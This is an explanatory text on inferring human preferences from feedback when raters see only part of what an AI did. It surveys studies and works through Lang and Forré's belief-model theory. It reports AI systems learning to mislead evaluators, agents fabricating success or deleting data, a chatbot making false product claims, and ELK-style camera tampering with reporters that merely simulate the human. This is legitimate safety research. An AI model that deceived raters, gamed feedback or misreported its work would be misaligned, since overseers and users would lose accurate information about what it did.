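Whether these sensitivities matter in practice depends on how people judge what they can't see or check. Lang and colleagues recall an early example from 2017, when Dario Amodei and colleagues reported that evaluators had mistaken the movements of a simulated robot hand for grasping. An evaluator who takes the picture at face value has a belief row with nearly all its probability on a successful grasp.

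Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how accurately people judged the output of small language models before and after RLHF. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to 250 questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written for 250 coding questions, with ten minutes for each program, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

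For the question-answering task, they trained one version on a general reward model fitted to users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena, and another on a reward model fitted to careful judgements made without a time limit. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved.

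| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted | Multiplier $1/(2q-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 5.4 → 28 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 7.0 → −5.9 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 2.7 → 12 |

The last column treats each evaluation as a noisy view that is right with probability $q$, and shows how much a learner would have to multiply the differences it saw. This is a simplification, because evaluators were not equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs. Still, the programming evaluators were at first about as accurate as the rater who is right two times out of three, and training moved their accuracy most of the way towards chance. In the second row, evaluators ended up worse than chance, so a learner that kept using their original accuracy would conclude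 that wrong answers were better than right ones.

Lower effort does not explain the change. Evaluators of answers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, its mistakes misled people far less often.

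These results could occur even if the rater's beliefs stayed the same. An evaluator may always believe that a program that passes a few simple tests is probably correct. This was reasonable before training, when wrong programs typically failed the first such test. After training, the system produced wrong programs that could pass all of an evaluator's tests, so the same belief could lead to more errors. A rater's accuracy therefore depends on the system as well, and a developer can't measure it once and reuse the figure after training.

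The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators then relied more on tests because they couldn't follow the logic. How much evaluators effectively observe therefore depends on how the program is written, even though all of it is on the screen. Inferring their preferences would require knowing which parts they read and understood.

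We can't tell from the experiment what the evaluators believed. They reported their confidence on a five-point scale, but Wen and colleagues warn against treating the answers as probabilities, because the bonuses discouraged evaluators from choosing 50 per cent. For programs, an evaluator who claimed full confidence earned \$9 if right and \$1 if wrong, while one who claimed 75 per cent earned \$4 if right and \$2 if wrong. To maximise expected pay, an evaluator should therefore have claimed full confidence in whichever judgement they leaned towards.

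### People who oversee agents

AI agents now carry out tasks with many more steps, so a rater can miss more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent trajectories in software engineering, computer use and science, and sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. Agents rarely noticed their first mistake and often continued while the run still looked correct. Even in some runs that counted as solved, agents had deleted data, corrupted systems or fabricated their success. The study did not test human raters, but it indicates how much a belief row for "the task succeeded" would have to cover. Whether an agent recovered depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, so even a well-informed rater would need a different level of suspicion for each task.

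*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. The researchers recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some made only generic checks or failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misinterpreted it.

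Each of these errors would affect the belief matrix differently. Someone who makes only generic checks never sees the defect, so the learner needs to know which checks they made. Someone who misreads the evidence believes in a trajectory that contradicts what they saw. This undermines the assumption that raters believe their observations, and without that assumption the learner can't rule out many false descriptions of the rater. Asking participants about their habits might not have helped either, because in a smaller preliminary study, 12 users accepted plausible outputs without evaluating them thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect.

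The way a system presents its work can change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but impactful errors when they used a standard display, which showed the agent's steps interleaved with summaries. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

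That change in confidence affects a belief-aware learner even if the rater's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the rater's impressions of a and b are right two times out of three under both displays, but the new display raises the rater's confidence in them from 0.67 to 0.8. The difference between the two observation returns then rises from 1 to 1.8. A learner that still uses the old belief matrix infers that b is worth 5.4 more than a, although the true difference is still 3. The developer would have to measure the rater's beliefs again after every change to the display. The same studies also found that users' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed. In that case the returns would change too, so measuring the belief matrix again for each display would still not be enough.

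## Describing the rater's beliefs by features instead of whole trajectories

A belief matrix has a column for every trajectory. An agent that picks one of ten commands at each of 20 steps can produce $10^{20}$ trajectories, and nobody reading its log assigns a probability to each one. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré consider it unrealistic that people form probability distributions over entire sequences of states, and prohibitive for a developer to specify one. Someone reading a log is more likely to conclude that the agent fixed about two bugs and may have deleted a test. Lang and Forré therefore describe the rater's beliefs by *features*, which are higher-level properties of a trajectory, and by how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present.

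Dialogue systems used a similar simplification much earlier. Zolnouri and Cayci mention systems that divided many possible user goals into groups of equivalent ones and tracked beliefs about the groups.

### The parts of the model

A human belief model has four parts:

| Part | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set | $\Omega$ | The properties that matter to the rater |
| Ontology | $\lambda(\vec s)$ | The actual strength of each feature in trajectory $\vec s$ |
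| Feature belief function | $\varepsilon(o)$ | The strength of each feature in the rater's opinion after observation $o$ |
| Valid reward objects | $V$ | The values of the features that the developer considers possible |

A *reward object* $R$ gives each feature a value. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these values weighted by the actual strengths, and the observation return is the same sum weighted by the believed strengths:

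$$G(\vec s) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \lambda(\vec s)_\omega\, R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \varepsilon(o)_\omega\, R(\omega)$$

We can write these as matrix products, $G = \Lambda R$ and $G_O = \mathcal{E} R$, where $\Lambda$ has a row for each trajectory and $\mathcal{E}$ has a row for each observation. The learner knows everything except $R$.

The set $V$ has to be a vector subspace, so a developer can use it to require that two features have the same value, but not that deleting tests is never good, because that is an inequality.

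Unlike the original theory, this model allows the rater's beliefs to be wrong even when nothing is hidden. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who reads all of an attempted mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The model also doesn't require the return to be a sum of rewards for single states. If a rater values rewrites only when they work, the model needs just one extra feature, "successful rewrite".

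### Two features and three observations

Suppose a rater judges a coding agent by the number of bugs it fixes, worth 2 each, and the number of tests it deletes, worth −3 each. The rater sees only short reports and forms these beliefs:

| | Bugs fixed, in the rater's opinion | Tests deleted, in the rater's opinion | Observation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
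| Report 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

For most of their theory, Lang and Forré assume that the learner gets the observation returns as numbers. If $x$ is the value of a fixed bug and $y$ that of a deleted test, reports 2 and 3 give

$$2x + y = 1, \qquad 4x + y = 5$$

so $x = 2$ and $y = -3$. Suppose the agent behind report 3 really fixed four bugs but deleted three tests. The rater thought this run was worth 5. The learner applies the recovered values to what actually happened and gets 4 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −1, which is what the run is worth to the rater.

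The rater's values can't be recovered if the rater thinks that the agent deleted two tests in the run behind report 3. All three beliefs then contain one deleted test for every two fixed bugs, so the three reports all give the same equation. Values of $2 + t$ for a fixed bug and $-3 - 2t$ for a deleted test fit the feedback for any number $t$. For example, $t = -2$ describes a rater who doesn't care about fixing bugs and likes deleted tests.

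Real raters usually compare observations instead of stating numbers, which reveals only the differences between those numbers. Comparing reports 2 and 3 gives $2x = 4$ but leaves $y$ undetermined, so the learner also needs to compare reports 1 and 2, which gives $x + 0.5y = 0.5$. Lang and Forré treat comparisons separately, for models in which the feature strengths add up to a constant. In these models, raising the value of every feature by the same amount shifts all returns equally, so comparisons leave only the usual additive constant undetermined.

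### Completeness

The feedback can't reveal a change $R'$ to the reward object if $\mathcal{E}R' = 0$. Such a change matters only if it is valid and alters the return of some trajectory. The ambiguity in the return is therefore

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap V)$$

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if this set contains only zero. The feedback then determines the return function, although it may not determine the value of every feature.

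In the failed recovery above, the undetectable changes are the multiples $t(1, -2)$. Each changes the return of a run with $b$ fixed bugs and $d$ deleted tests by $t(b - 2d)$. If the agent always deleted exactly one test for every two bugs it fixed, this would be zero for every run, and the model would be complete. Recovery fails because some runs don't have the proportions the rater expects.

Restricting $V$ can also make a model complete. Suppose the developer knew that deleting a test was one and a half times as bad as fixing a bug was good. Then $y = -1.5x$, and report 1 alone would give $0.25x = 0.5$, so $x = 2$.

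Theorem 2.11 extends the earlier weighted-sum test from state visits to features. A model is complete if the feature strengths of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the rater's beliefs after different observations:

$$\lambda(\vec s) = \sum_o w_o\,\varepsilon(o)$$

As before, the same weights turn observation returns into true returns. The run with four fixed bugs and three deleted tests has features (4, 3), which equal four times the belief after report 2 minus the belief after report 3. The observation returns for those reports are 1 and 5, so the run's true return is 4 × 1 − 5 = −1.

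If every reward object is valid, the condition is also necessary. When $\lambda(\vec s)$ is not such a sum, some vector is perpendicular to all the rater's beliefs but not to $\lambda(\vec s)$. Adding that vector to $R$ changes the return of $\vec s$ without affecting any feedback.

The theorem implies that if a rater never considers that an agent might delete tests, no amount of feedback on these reports reveals how much the rater would mind, because that feature's column is zero after every report. The developer has to choose observations that make the rater think about deleted tests, which in Lang and Forré's setup can include simulations of specific situations. A developer could also show only trajectories that people can evaluate correctly. The rater's beliefs about those are accurate, but the feedback reveals preferences about harder cases only if weighted sums of the features in the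 easy cases can produce every combination of features in the hard ones.

### The trajectory model as a special case

The original theory fits this framework if the features are states. The strength of a state is the number of visits to it, discounted if necessary, so $\Lambda = \mathbf{\Gamma}$. The rater's feature beliefs are the visits they expect after each observation, which makes $\mathcal{E} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}$. If all rewards are valid, the ambiguity is

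$$\mathbf{\Gamma}(\ker \mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}) = \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

because $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}R' = 0$ exactly when the change in return, $\mathbf{\Gamma}R'$, lies in the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$. This is the ambiguity of the original theorem.

The learner needs only the product $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}$, not the whole belief matrix, so two raters who assign different probabilities to the trajectories but have the same expected visits are interchangeable. In the earlier example with ten states, using the product shortens each row from as many as 100,000 entries to ten.

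Completeness means that the feedback determines the return. Lang and Forré also define the reverse property, *faithfulness*, which means that the return determines the feedback. In a faithful model, any valid change to the reward object that preserves all returns also preserves all feedback. The trajectory model is always faithful, because its rater averages over trajectories that can occur.

A rater who believes in impossible things may not be faithful. Suppose the rater sometimes suspects the agent of copying private data, although the agent has no access to any. How much the rater dislikes such copying affects the feedback but not the return of any possible trajectory. A learner can still recover the returns if its model of the rater includes the suspicion. Otherwise, it will attribute the rater's low scores to something else.

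### A model that presupposes the answer

Many different belief models can fit the same rater. The trivial model in Remark 2.3 has a single feature, "how good the trajectory is", with a value of 1. The feature's actual strength is the return $G(\vec s)$, and its believed strength is the observation return $G_O(o)$. This model reproduces the rater's returns and feedback exactly, and it is complete unless all feedback is zero.

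It is useless, though, because a developer would need to know $G$ to write down the ontology. The existence of a complete model that fits the rater therefore doesn't show whether we can recover the rater's preferences. The developer needs a model they can specify without already knowing what the rater wants.

### Models that cover the true one

In practice nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses, as Lang and Forré acknowledge. They therefore relax the requirement that the developer's model match the rater's. Let the true model have matrices $\Lambda$ and $\mathcal{E}$, and the developer's model $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$. The developer's model *covers* the true one if, for every valid reward object $R$ in the true model, it has a valid reward object $\hat R$ with

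$$\hat\Lambda\hat R = \Lambda R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{\mathcal{E}}\hat R = \mathcal{E}R$$

So whatever the rater's values are, the developer's model can represent both the returns and the feedback they lead to.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the learner can replace the true model with any complete model that covers it. The learner finds any valid $\hat R$ that fits the feedback and uses the returns $\hat\Lambda\hat R$. These are the true returns. Covering guarantees that at least one reward object fits the feedback and gives the true returns. Any other reward object that fits the feedback differs from it by an element of $\ker \hat{\mathcal{E}} \cap \hat V$, which doesn't affect the returns because the model is complete.

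Suppose a developer doesn't know that the rater thinks simply in terms of "bugs" and uses three features instead:

| | Crashes fixed | Display errors fixed | Tests deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This model covers the true one, because the two are equivalent when both kinds of bug have the value $x$. The developer can also be wrong about how many bugs of each kind the rater believes there are, as long as the total matches the rater's.

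However, the new model isn't complete, although the true one is. Values of 2, $2 + t$ and $-3 - t$ fit all three reports for any $t$. With $t = -5$, the learner would conclude that the rater dislikes fixed display errors and likes deleted tests. If a fourth report convinced the rater that the agent had fixed two display errors and deleted nothing, its observation return would be 4, so $t$ would have to be 0.

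The same trade-off applies in general. A model that covers the true one has at least as much ambiguity, because every undetectable change to the returns in the true model has a counterpart in the covering model. So if the true model is incomplete, every model that covers it is also incomplete. At the extreme, a model with a separate feature for every trajectory and every observation covers every possible rater, but under that model the feedback reveals nothing about the returns.

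Ordinary RLHF has the opposite problem. Lang and Forré show that, in their framework, its model fails to cover the true one. The naive learner's model is complete, but it can represent only raters whose observation returns equal their true returns. The learner therefore gets a definite but wrong answer, such as 5 instead of −1 for the run behind report 3.

### Translating one set of features into another

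Theorem 3.5 describes covering in terms of translations. Let $\Psi$ be a linear map from the developer's features to the rater's. If every reward object is valid in the developer's model, that model covers the true one whenever

$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\vec s) = \lambda(\vec s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Psi\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o)$$

for every trajectory and observation. In the example, $\Psi$ adds crashes and display errors together and leaves deleted tests unchanged. Given such a map, the developer's model can represent any reward object $R$ by $\hat R = \Psi^T R$, which values each of the developer's features by what it contributes to the rater's.

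The same translation has to work for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. If "tests deleted" meant deleted tests in the ontology but skipped tests in the rater's beliefs, the learner would apply the rater's opinion of skipped tests to deleted tests.

Lang and Forré also describe a case in which symmetry lets a developer cover the rater's features without knowing what they are. The features don't change under the symmetry, and the developer's model assumes only that the rewards don't change either. For example, a robot might work in one of two identical rooms, where it either tidies up or breaks a vase. The rater can see what it did but not in which room. Without further assumptions, the feedback gives two equations for four unknown returns. If each outcome is worth the same in both rooms, only two unknowns remain and the model is complete.

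The developer also no longer needs to know how likely the rater thinks each room is, because that probability multiplies two equal values. But if the rater prefers the left room to be tidy, the model can't represent that preference, and the developer can't tell this from the feedback, because two values always fit two observation returns.

### Using a foundation model's internal features

Foundation models are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data. As a model processes text, it represents the content internally as long lists of numbers, its *activations*. Lang and Forré make what they call a preliminary proposal to use the activations of adapted foundation models to mimic the rater's beliefs. Applied to their theory, this takes four steps:

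1. Give a foundation model the full record of a trajectory and use its activations as the actual feature strengths, $\hat\lambda(\vec s)$.
2. Adapt a foundation model so that, given only what the rater saw, its activations represent what the rater would believe. Use these as $\hat\varepsilon(o)$.
3. Find the linear reward $\hat R$ that best predicts the rater's feedback from $\hat\varepsilon(o)$.
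4. Score trajectories by applying $\hat R$ to $\hat\lambda(\vec s)$.

One example is the simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. The evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, so the activations in step 2 should represent a successful grasp, and step 3 therefore gives grasping a positive value. The activations in step 1 should show no grasp, so the trajectory gets no credit for one.

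This only requires that a linear map can extract the rater's features from the activations, so nobody has to list them. Lang and Forré see a striking similarity to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to translate a language model's activations into features that people can interpret. The success of that research gives some reason to expect that such a linear map exists.

### Obstacles to the proposal

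Activations are a very rich set of features, which helps with covering but makes completeness difficult. If they have 4,000 dimensions and the trajectories vary in all of them, completeness requires the rater's beliefs to vary in 4,000 independent ways too. Even if they do, the inference magnifies errors in any direction where the beliefs vary only slightly. This is most likely for things that raters seldom suspect, such as concealed failures.

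The rater's values can also fail to be linear in the features. For example, a rater might care about a fixed bug only if the agent deleted no tests. The developer can add "bug fixed and no tests deleted" as a feature, but the rater's belief about it doesn't follow from their separate beliefs about whether the bug was fixed and whether tests were deleted. If the rater gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of a fix without a deletion could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The rater's probabilities over whole trajectories would determine the exact value.

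The evidence from sparse autoencoders is also weaker than it looks. A typical autoencoder computes its interpretable features by applying a linear map to the activations and setting negative results to zero, so the features aren't fully linear in the activations. If a feature stays at zero until an activation passes some threshold and then grows, no linear reward on that activation can match it exactly. The developer could use the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations, but there are usually many more features than activations, which makes completeness even harder to achieve.

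The adapted model in step 2 also has to reproduce the rater's mistakes without changing what the activations mean. If the adaptation moved "bug fixed" to a different direction, the reward learned in step 3 would mean something different in step 4. The adapted model's beliefs may also have to depend on more than the log. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' beliefs about an agent's capabilities play a key role in their preferences. If so, two people who read the same log could judge it differently because one thinks the agent is more capable.

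A good fit to the feedback doesn't show that the model covers the rater. Suppose the developer's model of the coding rater has the right ontology but swaps the two columns of beliefs, so that after report 3 the rater supposedly thinks the agent fixed one bug and deleted four tests. The model is still complete, and it fits all three reports perfectly with values of −3 for a fixed bug and 2 for a deleted test, which would reward an agent for deleting tests. This is again the problem of inferring beliefs and returns together, since covering depends on the true returns, but the developer can check only the observation returns against the feedback.

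Lang and Forré don't claim to have solved these problems. They offer covering as an answer to the objection that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly, and they hope the proposal will motivate empirical work. Theorem 3.5 suggests an experiment in which researchers ask raters how strongly they think certain features are present, then fit a linear map that predicts the answers from the adapted model's activations. They could then apply the same map to the activations for full trajectories and check whether it gives the features' actual strengths. If it doesn't, the map doesn't work as a translation for those features. Even a success would support covering only for features that the researchers thought to ask about, on trajectories where someone could establish what really happened.

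## What is gained when the rater is not fixed

When a fixed rater compares the same observations again, the learner only gets more precise estimates of the same averages. To find the separate returns behind those averages, a developer can change what the rater believes or sees, add other raters, or let the rater question the system. Each change can supply new equations, but the learner has to know how the change affected the rater's choices.

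### A rater who knows the policy

Suppose the coding assistant's rater always knows how often the assistant rewrites programs, and updates by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that such a rater values every policy correctly on average (Proposition D.1). The rater's belief after each observation sequence matches the actual proportions of the trajectories that produce it, so

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec o} P^\pi(\vec o) \sum_{\vec s} P^\pi(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s} P^\pi(\vec s)\, G(\vec s) = J(\pi)$$

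The rater can still be wrong about individual programs, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For example, if the assistant rewrites 80 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of programs run, and two thirds of those are successful rewrites. The rater values a running program at ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 2.33, so the rater's average estimate is 0.6 × 2.33 = 1.4, which is the policy's actual value.

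Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. The rater would have to know the exact policy and the environment's true dynamics, and someone who knew both could calculate the policy's value without looking at any of its results.

Even with this rater, naive training can settle on the worse policy, although the rater is right about the assistant's average performance at every stage. The proposition covers the policy the rater expects, but training compares that policy with alternatives the rater doesn't expect. Whatever the assistant currently does, all running programs look the same to the rater and have the same positive observation return $v$. The naive learner therefore values patching at $v$ and rewriting, which crashes half the time, at $v/2$. Training produces an assistant that always patches, which is the worse policy. The rater then correctly lowers $v$ to 1, but the learner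 still values patching (1) above rewriting (0.5), so the policy stays the same.

A belief-aware learner does benefit, because each version of the assistant gives it a different average of the same two returns. Let $x$ be the return of a working rewrite and $y$ that of a slow patch, with a crash at 0. Feedback on a version that rewrites 40 per cent of the time and on one that rewrites 80 per cent of the time gives

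$$\tfrac14 x + \tfrac34 y = 1.5, \qquad \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 y = 2.33$$

The solution is $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, so the ambiguity is gone. The learner has to assume that the rater's values stayed the same between the two versions and that it knows what the rater believed about each.

### Beliefs that lag behind training

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person needs to know to form accurate beliefs about what an AI assistant has done. If the assistant's policy is fixed, knowing that policy and how the environment works is enough. If the policy changes after every round, the person also needs to know the rule by which it changes. A calibrated probability distribution over possible policies is enough instead.

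The second case is very hard for a rater whose own choices drive the training, because to predict the next version, the rater must predict the effect of their ratings. Real raters are more likely to judge each version by their experience of earlier ones.

Suppose the assistant has gone from rewriting 40 per cent of the time to 80 per cent, but the rater hasn't noticed, so the observation return of a running program is still 1.5. If the learner assumes that the rater has noticed, it replaces the 2.33 in the second equation with 1.5 and gets $x = y = 1.5$. This is the naive learner's estimate, and it leads to the same policy of always patching.

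If the rater's beliefs lag behind the agent's behavior, training could also alternate between rewarding hidden errors and rewarding open logging. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success and *r* = 1, training rewards hidden errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6. Once the agent hides every failure, a rater whose beliefs catch up will treat any log that shows only the drivers as a hidden failure, and training will switch to open logging. But an agent that always attempts the installation and logs openly never produces that log, so the rater gets no further evidence to keep their suspicion high. If it drops below 5/6 again, training will reward hiding again. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people made more errors after RLHF than before, is consistent with the first half of this cycle, but it didn't follow evaluators long enough to show whether their beliefs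 would catch up.

### Several raters with different beliefs

Two raters who want the same things but make different guesses about what is hidden can take the place of two versions of the assistant. The following example applies Lang and colleagues' choice rule to each rater separately, but the example is not theirs.

Outcomes a and c look the same, and b looks different. Both raters value a at 10, b at 4 and c at 0. On seeing the unclear outcome, the first gives a probability of 0.3 to a and the second 0.6. The first rater's choices show that the unclear outcome is worth 1 less than b, and the second rater's show that it is worth 2 more. If the learner sets b to 4, it gets

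$$0.3x + 0.7y = 3, \qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 6$$

so $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, the true returns of a and c. Neither rater could have revealed them alone.

The accuracy depends on how much the beliefs differ, because subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$x - y = \frac{6 - 3}{0.6 - 0.3} = 10$$

An error of 0.1 in one observation return changes this answer by 0.33. If the raters' beliefs were 0.3 and 0.35, the same error would change it by 2.

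The learner also has to know which rater made each choice. If it pooled the choices equally, it would find that raters pick the unclear outcome over b 57.5 per cent of the time, and would conclude that a typical rater values the unclear outcome at 4.3. Neither rater values it at 4.3, and the learner can't work out separate values for a and c from that number.

The method fails if the raters want different things. Suppose the second rater values a at 0, b at 4 and c at 15. That rater then values the unclear outcome at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 6, as before. The learner gets the same two equations and again concludes that everyone likes a best, although a is the second rater's worst outcome.

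A third rater would provide a check. Someone with the first rater's values and a belief of 0.8 should value the unclear outcome at 8. If this rater's choices imply 3 instead, at least one assumption is wrong, but the choices don't show whether the raters differ in their values, their sensitivity $\beta$ or their beliefs. Adding raters with unknown beliefs doesn't help, because each one adds an unknown as well as an equation. The developer still has to measure the beliefs separately, for every rater.

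### Paying for some complete views

A more direct solution is to show the rater everything in some of the comparisons. If the coding assistant's rater sees one working rewrite and one slow patch in full, their choices show that $x - y = 2$. Together with $\frac14 x + \frac34 y = 1.5$ from the partial views, this gives $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. One pair is enough here because there are only two hidden trajectories. If a log had many possible explanations, the learner would need many such comparisons, unless it could assume that similar trajectories have similar returns.

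Full inspection is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mixture of full and partial views. They cite Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, who studied a similar trade-off between a few accurate labels and many unreliable ones. A small language model produced the unreliable labels, at an assumed price of \$0.10 each, and correct labels cost \$1. A larger model trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose looked for the mixture that gave the most accurate model on three question-answering datasets:

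| Budget | Accuracy with the best mixture | Share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a very small budget, and buying only correct ones worked best on a large budget. For budgets in between, the best results came from using cheap labels for most of the improvement and then correct ones to improve the model further. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a different test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts.

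These figures probably overstate how well cheap labels would work when something is hidden from the rater. In the experiment, the cheap labels were right often enough to move the model in the right direction. But a rater who can't see suppressed error messages makes the same mistake every time the agent suppresses one, so more of those ratings would only reinforce the mistake. The developer would need full views of exactly those cases, and would have to find them without knowing in advance which logs omit a failure.

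### Feedback after the consequences

A rater can learn some hidden facts without investigating. A customer who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution will find out at home whether that was true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback at that later point. It distinguishes the *foresight value* of a conversation, which is what the user expects to gain given their beliefs when it ends, from its *hindsight value*, which depends on what happens afterwards. Foresight value corresponds to the observation return, and a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

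The method simulates consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would raise ethical problems. A simulated user decides what to buy, a language model generates the outcome, and an evaluator who can see that outcome compares conversations. Liang and colleagues used another language model in place of human evaluators and trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. They trained other chatbots on comparisons made right after the conversation.

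They then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only from the chatbot. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, buying an unsuitable product −1, and buying a suitable one up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
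|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied right after talking to either chatbot, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the second. The first chatbot did worse than one that persuaded everyone to buy nothing. In one example, the first chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

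When the rater can see a simulated outcome, the learner does not have to model what the rater believes about it, but the simulator's probabilities have to be right. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims do not affect the simulator's predictions. But the simulator's errors can still lead to the wrong policy. If a simulator predicted that rewritten programs work 30 per cent of the time instead of 50, the rater would value rewriting at 0.9 and patching at 1. A system could also learn to steer people towards choices whose results the simulator overestimates.

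Hindsight is often incomplete as well. In the study with people, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't find out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Similarly, a user whose program works may never find out that the agent deleted some tests.

Later feedback also helps if the rater's values change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that remembers a user's preferences, such as a favourite drink, while those preferences occasionally change. If the assistant asks questions only when it is unsure, it will confidently keep serving cola after the user has switched to coffee, and the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. If the user corrects it after each mistake, it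 makes at most about one mistake per change, so five changes over 1,000 requests would lead to about five mistakes. This requires the user to notice the mistake and the correction to reveal the right action. A user can easily notice the wrong drink, but would not correct a failure that was hidden from them.

### Asking the system what happened

The rater could also ask the system itself, which Lang and colleagues suggest as a way to bring the situation closer to full observation. The answers needn't be perfect. Suppose the rater who expects rewrites 40 per cent of the time asks how the assistant got the program to run, and the answer is right 80 per cent of the time. The rater's belief in a rewrite rises from 0.25 to 0.57 after the answer "rewritten" and falls to 0.08 after "patched". The observation returns are now 2.14 and 1.15 instead of 1.5 in both cases. The learner therefore has two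 equations, and their solution is again 3 and 1.

This works because the answers depend on what the assistant did, and the learner and the rater both know how reliable those answers are. It is hard to train a system whose answers depend on the facts even when nobody can check them. This problem is known as ELK, after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the paper's example, an AI system operates a vault that contains a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, and others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so the developers train another component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the system's internal computations.

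They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* works out what the system's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

People judge the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers on them and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If people made any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator would fit the data better because it would reproduce those mistakes.

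A human simulator doesn't help the rater of the coding assistant. This rater thinks a running program was probably patched, so the simulator always answers "patched". Because the answer never varies, the observation return stays at 1.5 and the learner still has one equation for two unknowns. A developer who tested the simulator only on cases that people can check would find no errors, and would wrongly expect it to be just as accurate elsewhere.

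### Attempts to train an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect training data that would distinguish the two reporters, and find a counterexample to each. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then provide the correct label, which would catch a reporter that copies an ordinary observer but not one that copies the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts. AI assistants could expand what people understand, but the system that runs the vault might still learn things that would take far more computation to explain. People could adopt the system's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

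*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns part of this argument into a theorem (Theorem 5.2), which assumes that the evaluator is always right during training and wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. This is because rewarding true answers and rewarding answers the evaluator would accept encourage the same behaviour throughout training. In the paper's example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if an engineer labels simple code perfectly, those labels don't determine how the model will label code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

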